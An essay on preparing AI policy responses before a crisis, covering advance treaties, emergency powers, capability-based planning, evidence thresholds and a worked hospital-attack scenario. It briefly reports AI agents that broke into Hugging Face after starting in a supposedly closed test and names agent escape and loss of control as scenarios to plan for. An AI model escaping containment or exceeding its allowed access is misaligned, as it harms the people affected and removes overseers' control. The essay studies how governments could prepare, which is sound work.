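Windows are short only for some measures. An emergency order needs a text almost at once, while supporters of an ordinary statute may have months to write one. AI could shorten that time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI systems greatly sped up AI research, governments would have much less time to adapt. Campaigners on most issues can also lose, regroup and try again over several elections while the danger stays about the same, as gabsherm points out in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, but campaigners on AI may not be able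 to.

Writing a proposal can be quick, but getting people to agree on it is slow. The Treasury's first proposal for the 2008 bank rescue was three pages long. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study cyber defence, is an example of slower preparation. It published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached US agencies through a software supplier. The 2022 law on reporting serious hacks drew heavily on those recommendations, and officials carried out about 80% of them within five years, according to gabsherm. Some of that would have happened anyway. But the commission's two chairmen were serving members of Congress, so its ideas had sponsors before the hack became public.

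Recent evidence supports the third premise. In spring 2026, the Trump administration revived government review of new AI models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump officials had mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials can adopt a bad idea just as easily. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* notes that the September 11 attacks made it easier for people who already wanted to invade Iraq to argue for an invasion, though Iraq had not carried out the attacks.

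*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* holds that when governments adopt policies they previously considered unthinkable, it is mostly because advocates skilfully exploited a crisis. Gabsherm writes that earlier proposals, relationships and trusted people almost entirely determine what crisis laws contain. Gabsherm's claim is too strong, because Congress added the most important part of its 1938 drug law only after people had died. Whether a text already existed also only weakly predicted which past disasters led to a law within a year. Preparation probably affects what a law contains more than whether it passes.

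### Treaties and emergency powers kept in reserve

The most detailed proposals come from Wilkinson and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for the international side of an AI crisis. They compare the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 by looking at whether people saw the event as a shared crisis, whether anyone had an accepted authority to act, which institutions already existed, and how closely the main players' interests matched.

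The financial crisis did best on these measures. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks could act quickly. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules, and they agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks. The crisis also hurt poorer countries, but they had little say in these reforms.

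The WannaCry ransomware attack cost England's health service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, partly through informal contacts with security companies. However, no international body was responsible for responding. During COVID-19, the World Health Organization could not make governments cooperate, and they competed for vaccines instead.

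Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers about equally and occurs in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. They base this on three cases, picked because the responses differed, which are too few to establish it. If they are right, though, many AI incidents would be unlikely to produce lasting rules. The Hugging Face breach, for example, did little harm in China or Europe. An AI failure that froze financial markets in several countries would be more likely to produce them.

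They mainly recommend that governments write "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties, technical terms and general approach to compliance in advance. The rest would come in modules, so that governments could adopt the part on biological weapons, for example, without the part on autonomous weapons. Existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. Helping to draft a treaty wouldn't commit a government to signing it, so countries that would reject a treaty today might still take part.

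One precedent cited for drafting in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A US-led draft had been ready for years before governments agreed. This shows that a draft can stay useful for years, but it is weaker evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster prompted the deal. The negotiators were also amending a treaty that nearly every country had already joined, and AI has no equivalent treaty.

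Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Governments would write emergency powers that start automatically when an event meets set conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system for a limited time and contact their foreign counterparts. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers.

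The difficulty is choosing the conditions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. If the threshold is too high, officials will have to wait while an incident spreads, but if it is too low, a president could use the power against a company for political reasons.

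### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan because they could be abused. They point to a dispute in which the US government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that a government might need to act just as forcefully in a real emergency.

Their alternative, "radical optionality", is to avoid strict rules for now and prepare the government to write good ones later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what that transformation would look like, that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years.

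Preparation would start with companies publishing their safety policies and reporting more sensitive details confidentially to a federal agency. Auditors would later check both. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without being fired, even when no law had been broken. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would provide this protection. Congress would also authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by statute and increase its funding. Private experts could join a reserve corps that officials would call in during an emergency.

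Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth its cost, given the small chance of improving such a large transition. That argument would justify almost any expense, so it can't help a government choose between hiring 50 evaluators and building a secure laboratory. They argue more persuasively that reporting duties and expert staff cost companies little and would help in a cyberattack, a loss of control or a year without an incident.

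Under the plan, a government could have excellent information about a dangerous model and still have no legal way to stop it. Emergency powers are meant to fill that gap. A narrow power to halt a specific model for, say, 14 days, with a court hearing before any extension, would fill part of it with less room for abuse than a general emergency law.

### Planning for more than one future

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues against preparing only for whichever AI risk looks most likely. It gives the example of Britain, where influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The government prepared for influenza, but its plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

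They start with the capabilities a government needs, such as being able to contain a model running on rented computers. They vary the scenarios within four classes of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks), for example by whether anybody intended the harm. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it and what harm it might do.

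In a small trial, researchers rated 13 capabilities for responding to AI incidents and judged that governments would need to prepare most of them beforehand to use them in time. Existing institutions seemed better placed for biological and cyber incidents than for loss of control, where some scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities. The abilities to get institutions moving and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The researchers did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and warn against relying on the ranking. The method is still useful because it can show planners how widely each capability is needed, for example that the same list of phone numbers is needed in ten scenarios and a particular shutdown tool in only two.

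Developers also need plans, because they can often act before a government knows anything has happened. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that they set up internal reporting of worrying behaviour and ways to cut off a model quickly. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) adds that separate company plans are not enough when an incident involves several organisations. It recommends that laboratories, cloud providers and regulators agree on what counts as a reportable incident, how to preserve evidence and when outsiders may see it. It draws on emergency planning, where Israeli and Jordanian responders wrote a joint earthquake procedure and practised it in a simulation.

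### What researchers should say, and to whom

Researchers often have useful proposals that the right officials have never seen. Gabsherm recommends getting to know congressional staff before a crisis, because members of Congress tend to trust people close to them more than outside experts. A proposal should be short enough to start a negotiation and sound enough to survive expert criticism. Staff should also see it before the crisis so they remember it when they need it. Meetings are easier to get than many researchers assume, according to *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*.

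The same incident can look like one company's mistake or part of a wider problem, and the first explanation people hear may stick. Some AI safety groups therefore plan in detail for the first 72 hours. That window seems to be a rule of thumb, and speaking first is risky if the facts are wrong. A researcher could say on the first day that the cause is unknown, explain how investigators could find out whether AI was involved, and send officials a list of records that companies should keep.

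Small warnings may also lose their effect if they arrive every week. People in the field have suggested that the world's AI safety institutes publish a joint report twice a year. This would give journalists and ministers a single event to notice, but it would be too slow for an urgent danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists related questions for researchers, including which events would persuade which decision-makers and how to get lasting reforms instead of "shallow, local patches".

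### A working plan

Some people who work on AI policy compare the moment before a major AI crisis to February 2020, when COVID-19 was about to take over politics. They advise every AI organisation to write a checklist for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. The organisation can then work backwards from the checklist to find what it lacks now, such as a contact on an important committee. Some groups apparently found such planning very helpful after the July 2026 breach. But these reports are weak evidence that planning changes the outcome, because they are second-hand and come from supporters of the idea, and Congress still passed no law in response to the breach.

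The table, written for a small policy group in Washington, combines this advice with the other proposals. The last column uses the invented hospital attack of February 2027.

| Part of the plan | What to settle beforehand | Entry for the hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Two or three likely ones that differ in who gets hurt and who is to blame | An AI-assisted attack closes hospitals |
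| Short text | One page that a congressional aide can read in five minutes | Developers must report such misuse within 72 hours and keep the records for two years |
| Long text | A full bill with definitions, penalties and an expiry date | The same duty, plus independent audits, protection for trade secrets and a yearly public report |
| Contacts | Named people who have already seen the short text | Aides on two committees, a cybersecurity official, a hospital association and two outside investigators |
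| Facts to verify | What the group must know before it blames AI | Whether the attackers used AI, which model, and what it did that they could not easily have done themselves |
| Spokesperson | One person and a deputy, both with interview practice | A doctor who has worked through a hospital cyberattack |
| Triggers | What evidence starts or stops each step | Calls on a credible report, a public statement once AI's role is likely, and the bill once the developer or government confirms it |
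| Review | Every six months, and after an election or major incident | Replace contacts who have left and check the text against new models and laws |

The incidents should be likely but different enough to reveal different gaps. This group might add an escape by AI agents during a test and an engineered outbreak. If one short text works for all three, a bad forecast would do the group less harm.

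The triggers depend on how costly a mistake would be. Let p be the chance that AI played an important part, B the benefit of acting if it did, and C the cost of acting if it did not. Acting makes sense when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C/(B + C)

If a mistaken public statement does as much harm as a correct one does good, the group should wait until p is above 50%. If a mistaken private call does only a ninth as much harm as a correct one does good, it can act once p reaches 10%. Nobody can measure these harms and benefits precisely, but the group can at least agree beforehand that a private call needs less evidence than a public statement.

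On day 2 of the hospital attack, a security firm reports signs that the criminals used AI. The group calls its contacts, says the report is unconfirmed, and asks the main AI developers to preserve their records. On day 6, one developer confirms that its model wrote much of the attack code. The spokesperson makes a statement the next day, and the aides receive the short text.

Without the scheduled federal report, politicians would feel pressure for 53 days. A group that started writing on day 6 and needed six weeks would finish on day 48, with five days left. The prepared group would have 46 days to negotiate and to ask a committee chair to commit publicly to putting the reporting duty in that year's defense bill.

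The federal report comes out on day 30. If it finds that the model mattered, the group adds the findings to the long text. If it finds that the criminals could easily have managed without AI, the group corrects its earlier statement, saves the AI bill for later, and leaves the hospital-security bill to people who know the subject.

### A usable warning may never come

Some critics doubt that an AI incident will ever give reformers the chance they are waiting for. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions for an incident to lead to an adequate response. The incident has to happen early enough and be shocking, sudden and surprising. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development rather than want more of it. A workable policy also has to be available.

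An engineered pandemic would be shocking, but people might never learn that AI had helped cause it. AI-controlled weapons might frighten the public but also make generals want to buy them. After a cyberattack, companies would offer AI as the defence. The piece concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. Its standard is demanding, because the incident would have to stop the race towards superintelligence. An incident with much less effect would be enough for a planner who wants a reporting law.

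*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two rivals racing to build advanced AI. If either builds it badly, both suffer, so a higher estimate of the damage makes winning and losing worse by the same amount and leaves the incentive to race unchanged. The incentive can even grow if each side thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. According to the paper, a severe incident could still matter if it led governments to make developers pay for the damage they cause. That is a reason to draft a liability law beforehand, because in this model an incident would not reduce the incentive to race without one.

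In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that many AI harms will make headlines. Near-misses rarely do, and job losses may arrive too gradually. Politicians may have moved on by the time investigators discover AI's part in a cyberattack or an outbreak, as they had by the time there was serious debate about where COVID-19 came from. Good safeguards could also prevent the small incidents that would have served as warnings, so that the first visible harm comes from a determined and well-resourced group.

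The breach of July 2026 counts against part of this argument, because it injured nobody and still led to bills and a Senate hearing. However, later resignations and disclosures were much of the reason for that response, so Leicht may still be right about near-misses that no insider talks about. Leicht proposes building more capacity to identify AI's role in an incident quickly, which is one of the best investments on any of these lists. It would also stop people blaming AI for attacks in which it played little part.

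Leicht also warns that the first big incident might concern deepfakes or jobs, and that politicians would then turn to unions or consumer groups instead of specialists in advanced AI. Once those politicians had taken positions, a later incident would change fewer minds. Leicht therefore recommends building alliances with such groups beforehand. The warning about the first incident looks right, since sexual images and chatbots have already prompted narrower laws than the specialists wanted. But those laws did not end the opportunity for broader legislation, because Congress was considering much broader bills by the summer of 2026.

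A warning also has little effect on people who can't interpret it. Suppose an AI system caused deaths in several intensive-care units. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on an explanation. Even if people understood the warning, they might not know what to do. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI developers to alchemists who see colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury is the poison. Preparing for an incident therefore includes explaining the danger beforehand and researching what would fix it.

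### Work that could be done now

Preparing for a crisis takes time that the same people could spend persuading politicians today. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI safety. It also estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. That estimate is the author's guess, but if it is even roughly right, ordinary meetings could achieve a lot without a disaster.

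Whether to spend a year preparing for an incident or lobbying without one depends on how likely the incident is and how much each option would raise the law's chance of passing. In the hospital attack scenario, the audit law had an 18% chance of passing within a year if the president opposed it. If a year of preparation multiplied the odds by 1.5, that chance would rise to about 25%, a gain of seven percentage points if the attack happens. If a year of lobbying without any incident would instead raise the law's chance from 5% to 8%, a gain of three points, preparing would be the better use of the year only if the chance of such an attack were above 3/7, or about 43%.

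All of these inputs are guesses, and the two kinds of work usually overlap. A meeting with a committee aide about a current bill also creates a contact for a later crisis, and the bill can become the long text. Preparation should therefore begin with work that helps whether or not a crisis comes. Work that is useful only in a particular disaster, such as a detailed media plan for an engineered outbreak, should be judged by how likely that disaster is.

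### Bad laws and wrong targets

Politicians who need to act quickly may choose a rule that sounds strict but makes things worse. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* gives the example of limiting the release of AI models while letting companies continue to train stronger ones. The public would then no longer know what the companies had built, and nobody would learn from problems with weaker models in ordinary use. Others reply that this rule would cut the companies' income and slow the industry. Because people who share the goal disagree about the rule's effect, a legislature should hear both arguments before an emergency.

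An incident can also lead policymakers to address the wrong problem. Abraham and colleagues warn that incidents that spread widely online but do little harm can distort policymakers' priorities. After a wave of AI-assisted hacking, for example, a government might restrict openly available models and do nothing about the ones companies keep for their own use. A crisis can also weaken rules if supporters of a narrow safety duty accept a clause that cancels stronger state laws.

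A text written in advance is no guarantee against any of this. Leicht compares preparation for the wrong AI crisis to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany, which the German army went around in 1940. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to control digital copying of music. Personal computers soon made most of it irrelevant. They add that rules are often hard to remove once adopted.

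Preparation helps most when it gives opponents time to find the faults. The policy group in the example could pay a lawyer who usually represents AI companies to look for loopholes and unintended costs. It could test the definitions against three incidents it didn't consider while drafting. The bill could also include an expiry date and require a public review before any renewal, although expiry dates did little to limit the Patriot Act.

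### False alarms

If researchers call every failure a warning of catastrophe, people will eventually stop listening. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because an AI company may be the only organisation that has the evidence. The plan's triggers partly address this problem by requiring more evidence for more public steps. A shared scale would also help. IST designed its framework for loss of control partly to help researchers communicate warnings to policymakers. A group that has already told officials what a level-two incident means can report one without implying that disaster is near.

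How a group corrects its mistakes matters as much as what triggers it to act. A group that retracts a mistaken claim within a day, and tells the officials who received the claim, will probably keep more of their trust than one that goes quiet. It should also record the incidents it decided not to publicise, so that it can check at each review whether its threshold is too high or too low.

### Preparing without wanting a disaster

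Using a disaster to pass a law can look opportunistic, especially if the law has little to do with what happened. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and say crises are not desirable. Some people in AI safety have been less careful and spoken of hoping for a warning shot. Other campaigners find this callous, because it means hoping that an incident will hurt people.

Preparing for a hospital attack is as acceptable as preparing for a flood. It becomes wrong when someone causes or encourages an incident, or withholds information that could prevent one, because the incident would be politically useful. Exaggerating a real event is also wrong, even to help pass a good law. A group that discovers a flaw in hospital software should report it at once, even though a fix would make its prepared bill less likely to pass.

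*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether researchers could set up controlled demonstrations that serve as convincing warnings. Showing legislators how a model behaves in a sealed test could inform them without hurting anyone. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face also started in what was supposed to be a closed test. Researchers should therefore use the weakest model that makes the point, keep it disconnected from outside systems and disclose that the demonstration was staged. They should not run a demonstration they can't reliably contain, however persuasive it would be.

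After a real incident, the group in the example should ask patients and bereaved relatives for permission before using their stories in its campaign, and it should not raise money from the attack while hospitals are still closed. It should also be able to explain how its bill would have prevented or limited the harm. If it can't, it should say openly that the bill addresses a different danger and argue for it on those grounds.
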